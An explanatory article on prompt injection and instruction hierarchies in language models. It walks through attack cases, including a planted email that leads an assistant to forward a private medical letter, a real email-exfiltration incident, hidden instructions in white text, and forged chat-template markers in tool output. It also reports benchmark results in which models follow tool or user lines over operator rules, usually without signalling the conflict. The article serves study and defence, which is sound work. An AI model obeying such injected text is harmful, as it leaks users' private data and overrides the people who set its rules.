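# Instruction-channel exploitation in language models

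## What instruction-channel exploitation is

Instruction-channel exploitation is a failure in which a language model obeys text from a source that has no authority over it. The model behind an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude receives rules from the company that built the assistant and requests from the user. It also reads web pages, emails and files, which strangers may have written. The model receives all of this as one stream of text, and it can act on a sentence in a stranger's email as though the user had typed it. Security researchers usually call attacks that try to cause this failure "prompt injection".

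### How a conversation becomes one sequence

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, predicts the next one, adds it to the end and repeats. Its predictions depend only on this sequence and the weights fixed by training. As Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) point out in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, if someone cuts a turn from the sequence, the model continues as if that exchange had never happened. The same sequence contains the user's requests, the model's own earlier replies and the contents of any web page it has just fetched.

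GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, might respond to "What is 1+1?" with "What is 2+2?" because it only continued the text it was given. To get answers from early models like this, users typed "User:" before the question and "Assistant:" after it, a layout common in the training data. In 2022 ChatGPT's software began adding the labels itself, and users could not edit them. Developers now call these labels roles, and each one records who produced a message. The system role carries the developer's standing rules (some products add a separate developer role), the user role carries the person's requests, and the assistant role carries the model's replies. Developers later added a tool role for material from outside and, in reasoning models, a role for the model's private working.

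The chat template is the fixed format that turns these labelled messages into a single sequence of tokens. Each message becomes an opening marker, the name of the role, the content and a closing marker. If the markers were ordinary text, anyone could type them and forge a message from somebody else. As Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) describe in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, modern templates address this with special tokens, which only the chat software can insert. If a web page contains the same characters, the software that splits text into tokens breaks them into several ordinary ones. The true source of any passage is therefore the role named after the most recent special token. A very small network could implement this rule, but trained models do not reliably follow it.

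A tool is a function outside the model, such as a web search or a mailbox, that the model calls by writing a request in a set format. The developer gives the model a tool description, which explains what the tool does. When the model makes a call, the surrounding software runs it and adds the result to the sequence as tool output. An agent is a language model that calls tools and acts on their results over several steps. The sequence grows with each step, and much of the new text may come from people neither the developer nor the user knows.

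Only the role labels distinguish these sources. *When Context Gets Root*, a 2026 analysis of the software that surrounds agents, argues that developers must give each input a labelled place, because otherwise the model could not tell a user's instruction from an attacker's text. The labels also rank the sources, usually system over user over tool output, and researchers call this ranking the instruction hierarchy. But labels are a weak barrier. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) points out that the same layers of the network process trusted and untrusted text, and that nothing in the architecture isolates instructions from data.

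### An inbox with one bad email

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise the day's inbox. The assistant has one tool for searching and reading mail and another for sending it. Three emails have come in: a colleague's note about a meeting, a receipt from a shop and a message from a stranger. The stranger's message looks like a routine enquiry, but one sentence in it tells the assistant to forward a private message, a letter from the user's doctor, to an outside address. When the model starts on its answer, its input holds these segments in this order:

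| Segment | Role label | Author of the words | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | System | The developer | Rules for the assistant and descriptions of the two mail tools |
| 2 | User | The user | The request for a summary |
| 3 | Assistant | The model | A call to the mail-reading tool |
| 4 | Tool | The colleague, the shop and the stranger | The three emails, including the sentence about forwarding the letter |

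Special tokens separate the segments, but none separates the colleague's email from the stranger's inside the fourth segment. The chat software correctly gave both emails the tool label, so any error from here on is in how the model handles the text.

The model should summarize all three emails. The summary may well mention that the third asks for a private letter to be sent to an unknown address, since the user would presumably want to know. If the model follows that request, it writes a call to the mail-sending tool. The software executes the call because it is well formed and the assistant has permission to send mail. The user then receives a summary that may not mention the forwarded letter.

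A request to forward an email can be legitimate or an attack, depending on where it comes from. In one of their tests, Edelman and colleagues drew the user's tasks and the attacker's tasks from the same pool, which included forwarding messages, so that only the source of a request determined whether it was legitimate. Developers also can't sort text into instructions and data in advance. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) illustrates this with emails, which have an instruction component and a data component whose contents depend on the context. A colleague's "please send me the agenda" is something to report if the user wants a summary, but something to act on, with the user's authority, if the user has asked the assistant to deal with whatever the colleague needs.

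The programmer Simon Willison (2023), in *Prompt injection*, described an early, hypothetical version of this case. A developer had shown a prototype voice assistant that read and answered email, and Willison asked what it would do with a message that told it to forward the most interesting recent emails to an attacker and then delete the evidence. Willison's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* describes a later, real case in the email product Superhuman AI. When a user asked for a summary of recent mail, one untrusted email led the assistant to submit the contents of dozens of others, including financial, legal and medical messages, to an attacker's online form. The company issued a fix.

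### Three conditions, and the cases at the edge

A channel is the route by which text reaches a model, such as the system message, the user's message, a tool description, a tool output or a saved memory. Instruction-channel exploitation occurs when:

1. text arrives through a channel that has no authority to give the instruction;
2. the model treats the text as an instruction; and
3. the model's behaviour changes against the wishes of those who do have authority.

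The stranger's email meets the first condition on arrival. The other two depend on what the model does with it. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* likewise distinguishes the presence of an injection from the success of an attack, so a detector that spots suspicious wording does not show that the wording controlled the response. For example, an assistant that quotes the stranger's sentence in its summary has processed an injection without failing.

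Jailbreaking mostly falls outside the definition. In a typical jailbreak, the user invents a story to coax the model into giving, say, a recipe for napalm. The text comes through the user's own channel, and the model breaks a rule without mistaking the text's source. Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* treats this as a separate issue from prompt injection, because developers who equate the two tend to conclude that prompt injection can only embarrass the company that made the model, and so they ignore a vulnerability in their own product. However, Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as prompt injection when the user's message imitates a more privileged role, such as a system prompt. This fits the three conditions, since a user's channel carries no authority to speak for the developer.

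An attack that relies only on false information falls outside the definition. Suppose the stranger's email contains only the false claim that tomorrow's meeting has moved to Friday. If the assistant repeats this and the user misses the meeting, the attacker has done harm without issuing any instruction, so the second condition is not met. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, a survey of agent security, class this as a separate weakness, in which the attacker manipulates the agent's evidence. They note that a few poisoned documents can bias an agent's conclusions even when its handling of instructions is unchanged.

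A small change of wording can determine whether a case counts as instruction-channel exploitation. The academic Mark Riedl once added a note to his web page, in white text on a white background, asking Microsoft's Bing to mention that he was an expert on time travel. Bing then described him that way. If the page had simply said he was an expert, Bing might have produced the same sentence, but because of false evidence rather than an instruction. The difference matters for defence because a model that perfectly separated instructions from data would not follow the note but could still repeat the false claim.

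The failure does not require an attacker. Willison (2024), in *Accidental prompt injection against RAG applications*, describes a demonstration chatbot that searched the documentation of one of his software projects before answering. When someone asked it about the meaning of life, it replied as a witty gerbil, because the search had found release notes containing a sample command that asked a model to pretend to be one. All three conditions hold here. *Agentic AI Security* (2025), another survey, divides prompt injection into intentional and unintentional kinds. It seems clearer to keep "prompt injection" for the attack and to call the gerbil reply an instance of the failure. The stray text can also come from the model itself. According to Ye and colleagues, Claude has a known pattern of writing something that sounds like a user's command and then treating it as a real one in later turns.

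Accidents of this kind are common enough to measure. In *The Curse of Helpfulness*, Su, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models a task, such as translation, and a reference text containing three harmless leftovers that resembled instructions, like a note about output format. A model passed only if it did the task, kept the format and ignored all three leftovers. In Qwen3, Alibaba's family of open models, the average pass rate fell from 66% for the smallest model to 38% for the largest when the models answered without reasoning first. A botched translation also counts as a failure, but larger models usually translate better, so distraction is the likelier cause of the decline. Reasoning before answering lowered the scores of the family's conventional models and raised those of its mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. No model in the study, including the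 proprietary ones, was fully robust.

### Where the names come from

The security company Preamble reported the flaw privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, according to its *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3*. Ten days later a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, asked whether services built on GPT-3 might be open to "a prompt-injection attack", and Willison credits that user with coining the term. On 11 September 2022 Riley Goodside showed that GPT-3, when asked to translate a passage into French, would print a taunt instead if the passage told it to. Adding a warning to the prompt that the passage might contain tricks did not help. Willison then made the term popular with his own post, four months after @himbodhisattva's.

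*Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) argued the next day that this was a security exploit and proposed the name "prompt injection". Developers were building products that joined their own prompt to whatever text a user submitted, so any user could try the same thing. On 15 September a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work, and users quickly got it to print nonsense, reveal its instructions and threaten to overthrow the president.

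Two months later, in *Ignore Previous Prompt*, Perez and Ribeiro (2022) measured how often simple handwritten attacks succeeded against 35 sample applications of GPT-3. Goal hijacking, their term for making the model print a string chosen by the attacker, succeeded in up to 58.6% of attempts. Prompt leaking, or extracting the developer's prompt, succeeded in up to 23.6%. They also found that the most capable version of the model was the easiest to hijack, while the weakest was hijacked in only 13.8% of attempts.

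In all of this work the attacker was the person typing. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) dropped that assumption in *Not what you've signed up for*. Assistants had begun to retrieve web pages and read email, so an attacker could leave instructions where an assistant would later find them, without touching the application. They named this indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on Bing Chat, which was susceptible to text that was invisible to the person viewing the page. Unlike the early examples, in which a user tricked a developer's product, indirect prompt injection lets a third party turn the assistant against its own user, as the stranger does in the inbox example.

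Writers use several names for the underlying weakness, with slightly different meanings. Ye and colleagues use "role confusion" to mean that a model internally treats text as coming from a role other than the one on its label. "Instruction–data confusion" means that a model takes content for a command. Xu and colleagues call the failure to keep content and commands apart "instruction boundary collapse". They trace it to the single mixed context, which gives a model no verifiable way to tell who has what privilege. A model could show instruction–data confusion without role confusion if it correctly registered the stranger's email as tool output but obeyed it anyway. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can tell from the model's output alone which of these two confusions occurred.

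### SQL injection and the confused deputy

Willison named the attack after SQL injection, an old flaw in websites. SQL is a language that programs use to query databases. The flaw arises when a programmer builds a query by joining fixed text to whatever a visitor enters in a form, such as a username. If the visitor enters a quotation mark followed by a command, the quotation mark ends the username early and the database runs the rest as code. In Willison's example, the command deletes the table of users. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries. They send the query with a placeholder and supply the username separately, so the database treats the username as a value, whatever characters it contains.

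Willison at first hoped that language models could similarly take instructions in one field and data in another. OpenAI already offered a model with two such fields, but text in the data field could still hijack it. Four days after naming the attack, Willison wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no reliable way to beat prompt injection. By April 2023 he judged the two-field solution extremely difficult, if not impossible, on current architectures. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has since warned that developers may never fully fix the problem.

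The analogy with SQL injection is limited because a database can store a username without interpreting it, whereas an assistant must interpret an email to summarise it. The same network that interprets the email also chooses the assistant's next action. Special tokens provide some of the protection of a parameterised query because they stop an outsider from forging a message boundary, but they do not limit how the words inside that boundary affect the model.

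A second idea from computer security, the confused deputy, explains why the consequences can be so large. A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate powers for them, when they don't have those powers themselves. Norm Hardy described the original case in 1988. A compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write to a directory that held both its usage statistics and the company's billing records. A user who had no access to the billing records named the billing file as the compiler's output file, and the compiler overwrote it. The system had checked whether the compiler could write there, but not who it was writing for.

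Xu and colleagues apply the idea to agents, which act with the user's privileges. In the inbox example, the stranger cannot open the doctor's letter, but the assistant can open it and forward it, because the mail server accepts requests from an authorised program. How much an attacker gains therefore depends on what the assistant is allowed to do. When Willison got a translation program to answer in eighteenth-century pirate English, he saw little harm in it, because the program could only return text to the person who had tricked it. He thought the danger became serious once developers gave models tools that could send messages, run searches and execute code.

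## Which source a model should obey, and where it breaks the ranking

The mail server in the inbox example accepts any well-formed request from the assistant, so the model itself has to work out whose instructions it is following. Developers intend it to use the instruction hierarchy, which ranks sources so that the model follows the higher-ranked one when two instructions conflict. Many models break this ranking even in simple conflicts with no attacker involved, such as whether to answer in English or French.

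### From a proposal to a published policy

The ranking comes from *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), by Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI. They compared a language model to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges, so a stranger's code can reach private files. Operating systems solved that problem by giving programs different levels of access, and the researchers wanted models to treat messages similarly. System messages, which only the application's developer can write, have the highest privilege, followed by user messages, the model's own outputs, and finally tool outputs.

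A model should follow a lower-ranked instruction if it is compatible, or "aligned", with the higher-ranked ones. Suppose the system message sets up a car salesman bot. If the user tells it to speak Spanish, the instruction is aligned and the model should comply. If the user tells it to become a gardening helper or to sell a car for one dollar, the instruction is "misaligned". Wallace and colleagues also count unrelated requests as misaligned, such as asking the bot to explain the Navier–Stokes equation. The model should ignore a misaligned instruction and continue its task, refusing only if it cannot otherwise proceed.

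In some tasks, no instruction in the user's text counts as aligned. In one example, the developer asks for the main verbs in the user's text, which is an order to become a greeting bot and output a set phrase. The correct answer is "are, output", the verbs in the order.

Wallace and colleagues also trained their model to ignore every instruction it found in web pages and tool results. They noted that a model that never followed lower-ranked text would resist prompt injection but be much worse at following instructions, and they listed the handling of tool outputs among the things to refine. Ignoring every such instruction works for a web search, but not when the user has asked the assistant to read an inbox and deal with whatever a colleague needs.

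OpenAI has since included a ranking of this kind in its Model Spec, the public document that describes how it wants its models to behave. The first version, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, ranked the platform (OpenAI itself) first, followed by the developer, the user and the tool. By default, models had to treat instructions inside quoted text, file attachments and tool outputs as information. In the next year's version, according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the order was platform, developer, user and guideline, and models were supposed to ignore untrusted data by default. When instructions at the same level conflicted, that version ranked explicit instructions above implicit ones, and then later instructions above earlier ones.

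OpenAI ranks its own policies as well as other people's messages. Its *Model Spec* (2025) combined root-level rules with defaults at the user and guideline levels, which users or developers can override. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives an example of each. If a user wants help making a bomb, the model should keep to a hard safety rule. If a user asks to be roasted, the request should generally override OpenAI's policy against abuse, because OpenAI ranks that policy below the user.

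The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec, dated 29 October 2026, reorganises the guidance around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). The chain of command, OpenAI's name for the ranking, now falls under that value. OpenAI sets boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model subject to both (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged. One difference is that the list of risks now has a separate entry for manipulation by third parties, where the old list had a single entry for harmful instructions.

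A new subsection covers how past conversations, memories and other context should inform the model's view of what people want. This gives outside text a second legitimate use, as evidence about the people who have authority. A saved note that the user prefers short answers can affect a reply even if it isn't an instruction, because it helps show what the user wants.

The Model Spec describes how OpenAI intends its models to behave. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's caveat that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

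### The same email as data and as an instruction

A ranking tells a model which instruction prevails, but the model must first find the instructions. In *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, Kariyappa and Suh of Nvidia give this problem a formal statement. Each message m has a privilege level, and the levels form a strict order:

system ≻ user ≻ history ≻ tool

"History" means earlier parts of the conversation. A context C is the chronological list of all messages so far, each with its level. Every message has an instruction part, the behaviour requested, and a data part, the content for the model to process without acting on it. Either part can be empty, and both depend on C as well as on the message.

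Let I(C) be the set of all the non-empty instruction parts in a context. The model should follow the active instructions, which are those that no conflicting instruction outranks:

A(C) = { i ∈ I(C) : no j ∈ I(C) both outranks i and conflicts with i }

Two instructions conflict if obeying one would violate a constraint the other imposes. The constraint can be an explicit ban or an unstated requirement that the model stay within what higher-ranked people have authorised.

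Kariyappa and Suh illustrate this with a company assistant. Its system message forbids sharing project details with anyone outside the company. An email arrives from an outside address and asks when the next model will be released. What the assistant should do with it depends on the user's request:

| | The user asks for a summary of new emails | The user asks for replies to new emails |
|---|---|---|
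| Instruction from the system message | Share no project details outside the company | Share no project details outside the company |
| Instruction from the user | Summarise | Reply |
| Instruction from the email | None; the question is content to report | Reply with the release date |
| Active instructions | Keep the rule; summarise | Keep the rule; reply, but leave out the release date |

In the second column, the user has given the sender some authority, but the email still has a low privilege level. The system message outranks the email, so the assistant should reply without giving the date.

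Nothing in the inbox example explicitly forbids forwarding the doctor's letter, but a user who asks for a summary has not authorised forwarding. The stranger's instruction therefore conflicts with the unstated limits of the request, and the model should disregard it. The case is harder if the user has told the assistant to handle whatever the senders need. Forwarding a document might then be what the user wanted, or it might be theft, and the ranking cannot settle which. The model has to judge how much the user meant to delegate.

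The definition also does not settle ties. If two instructions at the same level contradict each other, both remain active, although no reply can satisfy both. OpenAI's 2025 rules fill this gap by giving priority to the later instruction.

### How often older models kept to the ranking

*Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on contradictions simple enough for a program to check the result. It combined 100 writing tasks, such as a blog post about a trip to Japan, with six pairs of incompatible constraints, including English against French, all capitals against all lower case, and at least ten sentences against fewer than five. The system message contained one constraint, and the user message contained the other along with the task. Using each pair both ways round gave 1,200 test items.

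When given only one constraint, the models followed it in 75% to 91% of cases. When two constraints conflicted, they followed the system message's constraint in an average of 9.6% (Qwen-7B) to 45.8% (GPT-4o mini) of replies. Telling the models that they must always follow the system constraint helped some of them. With this wording, GPT-4o reached 63.8% on the simpler prompts, the study's best result for conflicting constraints. Larger models did not always do better, as GPT-4o averaged 40.8%, less than GPT-4o mini.

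All six models also favoured lower case over capitals and more sentences over fewer, independent of the instructions' rank. Always putting the lower-case rule in the system message would therefore have made the hierarchy look stronger than it was, so it matters that each pair is tested both ways round.

Geng and colleagues then put both constraints in a single user message and attributed them to people of different standing, such as a chief executive and an intern. They compared how often three models followed the higher-status constraint with how often they had followed the system message, counting only replies that satisfied exactly one of the two:

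| Model | System over user | Chief executive over intern | Scientific journal over blog | Majority over minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 14.4% | 54.0% | 57.3% | 65.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.6% | 32.4% | 36.8% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 47.5% | 70.0% | 73.2% | 77.8% |

They conclude that social hierarchies learned from ordinary text influence models more than the system and user roles, which developers add in later training. The evidence is uneven. Each constraint carried the higher-status attribution as often as the lower one, so a model that ignored the attributions should follow the higher-status constraint about 50% of the time. Attributing a constraint to the chief executive barely changed Qwen-7B's choices, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed the intern more often. Only the appeal to a majority clearly raised obedience in all three models. Still, it seems that wording inside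 a message can affect a model's choice at least as much as the message's official role.

The six models are now old. OpenAI reports that GPT-4o complies with its full Model Spec 72% of the time, compared with 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The gains include better adherence to the chain of command. These scores cover everything from safety to tone, so they are not comparable with the obedience rates in *Control Illusion*, but they suggest that GPT-4o is a poor guide to OpenAI's current models.

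### Three stages at which a model can fail

An obedience rate shows how often a model breaks the ranking but not how it went wrong. Kariyappa and Suh split the process into three stages and assign each failure to the earliest stage that broke:

- Instruction identification. The model's written reasoning omits or misstates an instruction that should be active.
- Conflict resolution. The reasoning finds the relevant instructions but picks the wrong ones to follow, because it misses the conflict, gets the source of an instruction wrong or applies the ranking incorrectly.
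- Response realisation. The reasoning reaches the right decision, but the reply or tool call does not carry it out.

In the inbox example, an assistant would fail at identification if its reasoning lost track of the user's request for a summary. It would fail at conflict resolution if it mistook the stranger's sentence for the user's. It would fail at realisation if its reasoning settled on reporting the sentence but it then wrote a call to forward the letter. Role confusion, the internal misattribution that Ye and colleagues describe, would therefore count here as a conflict resolution failure, if it showed up in the reasoning at all.

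To find out which stage fails in practice, Kariyappa and Suh adapted IHEval, a set of conflicts between system and user messages. They placed the system instruction at the start of a conversation and the conflicting user message at the end, with zero, four or eight harmless exchanges in between. Each length had 541 conflicts over formatting rules, such as word counts or required words, and 1,860 over safety rules, such as not revealing a protected phrase. A program checked whether each reply complied. When a reply did not, a judge model read the reasoning and identified the stage that had failed.

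They tested Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Failures generally became more common as the two instructions moved further apart, especially on formatting rules. With no exchanges between the instructions, Qwen's formatting failures mostly involved finding both instructions but resolving the conflict wrongly. As the conversation grew, it increasingly failed to bring up the system's rule at all. Gemma showed the same shift but failed less often overall.

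The pattern was different for safety rules. Gemma complied with nearly all of them at every conversation length. Qwen failed more often, mainly at conflict resolution rather than at finding the rule. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed slightly more as conversations grew, mostly at realisation. Developers would need a different fix for each model, which they could not tell from a single compliance score.

In one realisation failure, the system message defined a secret access code and prohibited the model from including it in any response. The user asked for pseudocode (a sketch of a program in near-plain language) describing the system's instructions. The model's reasoning included the rule, but the pseudocode in its reply contained the access code. The model failed to follow a rule it had correctly identified, and it had not mistaken the user for someone with more authority.

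Cases like this rely on the written reasoning as a guide to what happened inside the model. Kariyappa and Suh treat it as diagnostic evidence, not as an infallible record. A model might write a correct analysis that has little influence on its reply, and the method would classify that as a realisation failure even if the fault lay earlier.

A smaller experiment shows a stronger effect of distance. The system message contained the line "Only respond in English" among other general rules, and the final user message asked the model to rewrite its previous answer in French. Gemma kept to English in 61.7% of trials when one exchange separated the two instructions, and in none when eight did. Yet when the researchers asked it whether the user's message conflicted with a higher-ranked instruction, it answered with near-perfect accuracy at every distance. The rule was still available to the model,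 but the model did not apply it when responding to the user's request. Kariyappa and Suh later use this gap to build methods in which a model monitors itself. However, the fall to zero comes from one rule and one request, and Gemma did much better on the 541 formatting conflicts.

All of these conflicts set the system message against the user. On AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants attacks in tool outputs, the models did far better even without extra protection. Gemma carried out the attacker's task in 3.69% of cases, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 in 0.53% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. A model can therefore break a formatting rule and still resist familiar attacks in a tool output, perhaps because those attacks look suspicious and a user's request for French does not.

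### Position, role and label

A system message comes before the user message, has a different role, and usually reads like a policy. When a model ignores it, any of these differences could be the reason. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) separated them by keeping the text of each instruction fixed and changing only how it reached the model.

The WhoWins benchmark has 1,080 scenarios, each with a task and up to five conflicting instructions. The tasks involve choosing which tool to call, where to save a file, how to format an answer, what order to carry out three steps in, or whether to refuse an action. The instructions come from five sources: the operator (the business that deploys the agent), a configuration file in the code repository, the user, a tool result and a saved memory note. The operator's instructions and the configuration file both appear in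 the system message. In one scenario, each source specifies a different style for naming the fields in a data file. Qwen3-8B used the style from the tool result instead of the one from the operator, the configuration file or the user.

Laddha and colleagues ran 14 open-weight models, meaning models whose weights anyone can download. Twelve came from Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Qwen 3.5 families and two from OpenAI's gpt-oss. The Qwen models ran both with and without reasoning before the answer, which makes 26 configurations, and a program scored 1,887,356 replies. The percentages below are shares of "decided" replies, in which the model followed one of the competing instructions. Each range covers all the configurations in a family:

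| | Qwen 3 | Qwen 3.5 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the first of two lines in one message | 72–90% | 80–95% | 75–76% |
| Followed the first of two lines in separate messages | 25–48% | 23–63% | 53% |
| Followed an operator line at the start over a later line from another source | 6–17% | 12–42% | 63–76% |
| Followed the later line when user, tool and memory lines met in both orders | 69–89% | 60–81% | 51–58% |

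When a user's line and a memory note shared one message, every configuration usually followed whichever came first. Putting the same two lines in separate messages reduced how often configurations followed the first line by 20 to 61 percentage points, and 16 of the 26 configurations then followed the later line more often. A benchmark that puts both instructions in one prompt can therefore misrepresent how an agent handles a conflict spread over several messages.

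The same preference for the first instruction conflicts with OpenAI's 2025 rule for ties, which favours later instructions. When the operator's policy and the repository's configuration shared the top message, each came first half the time, so their labels cannot explain the preference. The models followed the second line in only 11% to 36% of decided replies. The two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI trained, followed it in 29% and 33%, although the rule would have them follow it every time.

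The families differed most in how often they followed the operator. When an opening operator line conflicted with a later line from the user, a tool or memory, every Qwen configuration followed the operator less than half the time. Qwen 3 followed an opening operator line even less often than an early line from one of those other sources. The larger gpt-oss model followed the operator in 76% of decided replies, and the smaller one in 63%. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to rank these sources, which plausibly explains the difference. But the families also use different chat formats, and gpt-oss often took no action. When Laddha and colleagues included those replies, the operator's share fell to 51% for the larger model and 35% for the smaller.

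The contest between the user and a tool result is the closest match to this report's inbox example. The user's line won in 77% of decided replies from gpt-oss-20b and 69% from gpt-oss-120b, but in only 53% from Qwen3-14B without reasoning. The gap between the user and the lowest-ranked source can therefore be small. These figures don't measure how often prompt injection succeeds, because the tool in WhoWins reads a configuration, which an agent often has good reason to follow.

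The role itself had a less predictable effect. Laddha and colleagues placed the operator's line first, either in the real system message or in a user message labeled "Operator policy for this deployment." In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, all 26 configurations followed the line less often when it was in the system message, by 6 to 49 percentage points. This is the reverse of the intended hierarchy, in which the system message outranks the user message.

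The surrounding text probably caused the drop. Chat templates put tool definitions in the system or developer message, so a policy there sits beside technical material, whereas a labelled user message comes after it. The experiment could not separate the two effects. In formatting tasks, which had no such tools, no configuration showed the drop, and on gpt-oss the real role raised the operator's share by 11 to 14 points. When the operator's line came last instead of first, gpt-oss followed it in about 88% of decided replies in the real role and in 54% to 63% as labelled user text. The real role therefore makes gpt-oss more likely to follow the operator, but the position of the message and the text around it can outweigh that effect.

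Agents often face more than two instructions at once. A developer could work out a model's ranking of sources from two-way conflicts if the odds between two sources stayed the same whatever else was in the conversation, an assumption known as Luce's choice axiom. Laddha and colleagues fitted statistical models to the two-way conflicts and used them to forecast conflicts among three and five sources. Accounting for where the task appeared improved the forecasts in every configuration. Adding a fixed strength for each source improved them for both gpt-oss models and 10 of the 14 Qwen 3.5 configurations, but only 3 of the 10 for Qwen 3. Even a reference built from the outcomes of the larger conflicts matched the winner in only 44% to 70% of replies. Some models seem to have no stable ranking of sources.

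Stating the ranking explicitly helped. In one experiment, each instruction had a priority number, and the system message explained that the lower number wins. Reasoning before the answer generally made models more likely to obey this rule. With reasoning, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B's obedience rose from 76% to 95% of decided replies, but no configuration followed the order of even two priority levels in 95% of all usable replies. When conflicting instructions had no priority numbers, reasoning did not consistently help. It usually made Qwen 3 more likely to follow an opening operator line and Qwen 3.5 less likely.

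WhoWins does not test the most widely used closed models, and companies that serve such models may add instructions and filters that outsiders cannot see. Most of its instructions are single lines in English, written by AI agents and reviewed by the researchers, and longer text can change the result. When the researchers placed the instructions inside realistic documents, the share of gpt-oss replies that followed an opening operator line fell by 15 to 30 percentage points. The most important limitation is that most of the conflicts are harmless. A model with no preference between two file names might behave differently if one instruction told it to send out private data, so the study measures ordinary behavior more than resistance to attack.

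Those habits are hard for a user to notice. Laddha and colleagues used keyword patterns to detect replies that mentioned the conflict or hedged, and found them in at most 2.92% of decided replies to two-way conflicts in any configuration. The older models in *Control Illusion* acknowledged the conflict in 0.1% to 20.3% of replies. Replies that acknowledged it often followed the wrong instruction anyway, although those from the two GPT-4o models almost never did. When a model follows a line in a tool result instead of the user's request, its answer will usually show no sign of the conflict.

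## How models judge who is speaking

When a model follows instructions in outside text, the reply rarely shows whether the model mistook that text for the user's words or recognised the source and obeyed anyway. To find out, researchers look at the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of the network computes for every token.

### A simple rule that models fail to learn

Mistakes about the speaker are surprising because the correct role is always the one named after the most recent special token, as long as outside text cannot contain special tokens. Edelman and colleagues prove that a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, needs only two layers with one attention head each to apply this rule. An attention head lets a token gather information from earlier tokens, giving more weight to those that score higher.

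In their construction, the network has to work out whether the model is replying to a user or to a tool. The first head marks each token that directly follows the start of a message. The second head then looks for the role name that counts, and it scores the token at position j as

score(j) = κj + β[n(j) + s(j) + ηf(j)]

Here n(j) is 1 if the token is a role name ("user" or "tool") and 0 otherwise. s(j) is 1 if a real start marker comes just before the token, and f(j) is 1 if ordinary text that imitates a marker does. Because β is large, a role name after a real marker outscores every ordinary word, and the small term κj favours the latest such name. η sets how much an imitation counts. The network always finds the true speaker when η = 0, but when η = 1 it picks the latest role name after any marker, including one that an attacker typed.

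Ordinary training conversations contain no imitation markers, so f(j) is always 0 and both versions of the network give identical answers, which means that training on such data cannot favour the safe version. A network that ignored markers and judged by content would also do well, since users tend to write short requests and tools tend to return structured data. Edelman and colleagues therefore see role mistakes as a failure of generalisation, in which several rules fit the training data and models have learned ones that fail on unfamiliar input. Their proof shows that a small network can implement each rule, but not which one training will produce.

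The safe rule also relies on software outside the model. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Same Bytes, Different Authority* that common serving programs such as vLLM convert a marker's characters inside a tool result into the real special token, which makes the forged boundary indistinguishable to the model from a genuine one. Developers can switch on an option that keeps such text as ordinary tokens, but it covers only the markers that a configuration file declares special. In 33 of the 67 distinct configurations examined, the option misses markers that surround tool outputs. Of the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face, 255 use one of those 33 configurations. Edelman and colleagues kept imitation markers as ordinary text in their tests, so a model that followed the rule would have made no mistakes.

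### A probe for perceived roles

Ye and colleagues wanted to measure which role a model internally assigns to a piece of text. They used a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. Training it on ordinary conversations would not have worked, because text with a user label nearly always sounds like a user, and the probe could have learned the sound instead of the label. They removed that shortcut as follows:

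1. They took 250 passages of ordinary web text for each model.
2. They wrapped every passage in the markers of each of five roles: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. Random filler kept the position of the passage from giving the role away.
3. They ran the results through the model and collected the activations of the passage's own tokens, leaving out the markers.
4. At each layer they trained a probe to predict the label from the activations.

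Since the same passage appears under every label, the probe can only learn what the label itself does to the activations. For a token with activation h, it gives each role r a probability:

P(r | h) = exp(wᵣ·h + bᵣ) / Σₖ exp(wₖ·h + bₖ)

Training sets the weights w and offsets b. Ye and colleagues call the probability of the user role "Userness" and define Toolness, Systemness and so on the same way. Their main figures are averages over many tokens at a middle layer.

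They then applied the probe to a short conversation about growing tomatoes between a user and gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open-weight models. They ran it with correct labels, with no labels, and with a single user label around everything. The table gives the average probability of the role in which each passage was originally written:

| Original role of the text | Correct labels | No labels | Everything labelled as user |
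|---|---|---|---|
| User | 74% | 75% | 82% |
| The model's reasoning | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| Assistant | 96% | 92% | 92% |

The probe identified roles well in correctly labelled conversations, although it had seen no conversations in training. It did almost as well without labels, even though it had learned only to detect labels. Reasoning labelled as user text had a Userness of only 2%. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model represents "labelled as reasoning" and "sounds like reasoning" in the same way, and that how text sounds outweighs its label when the two conflict.

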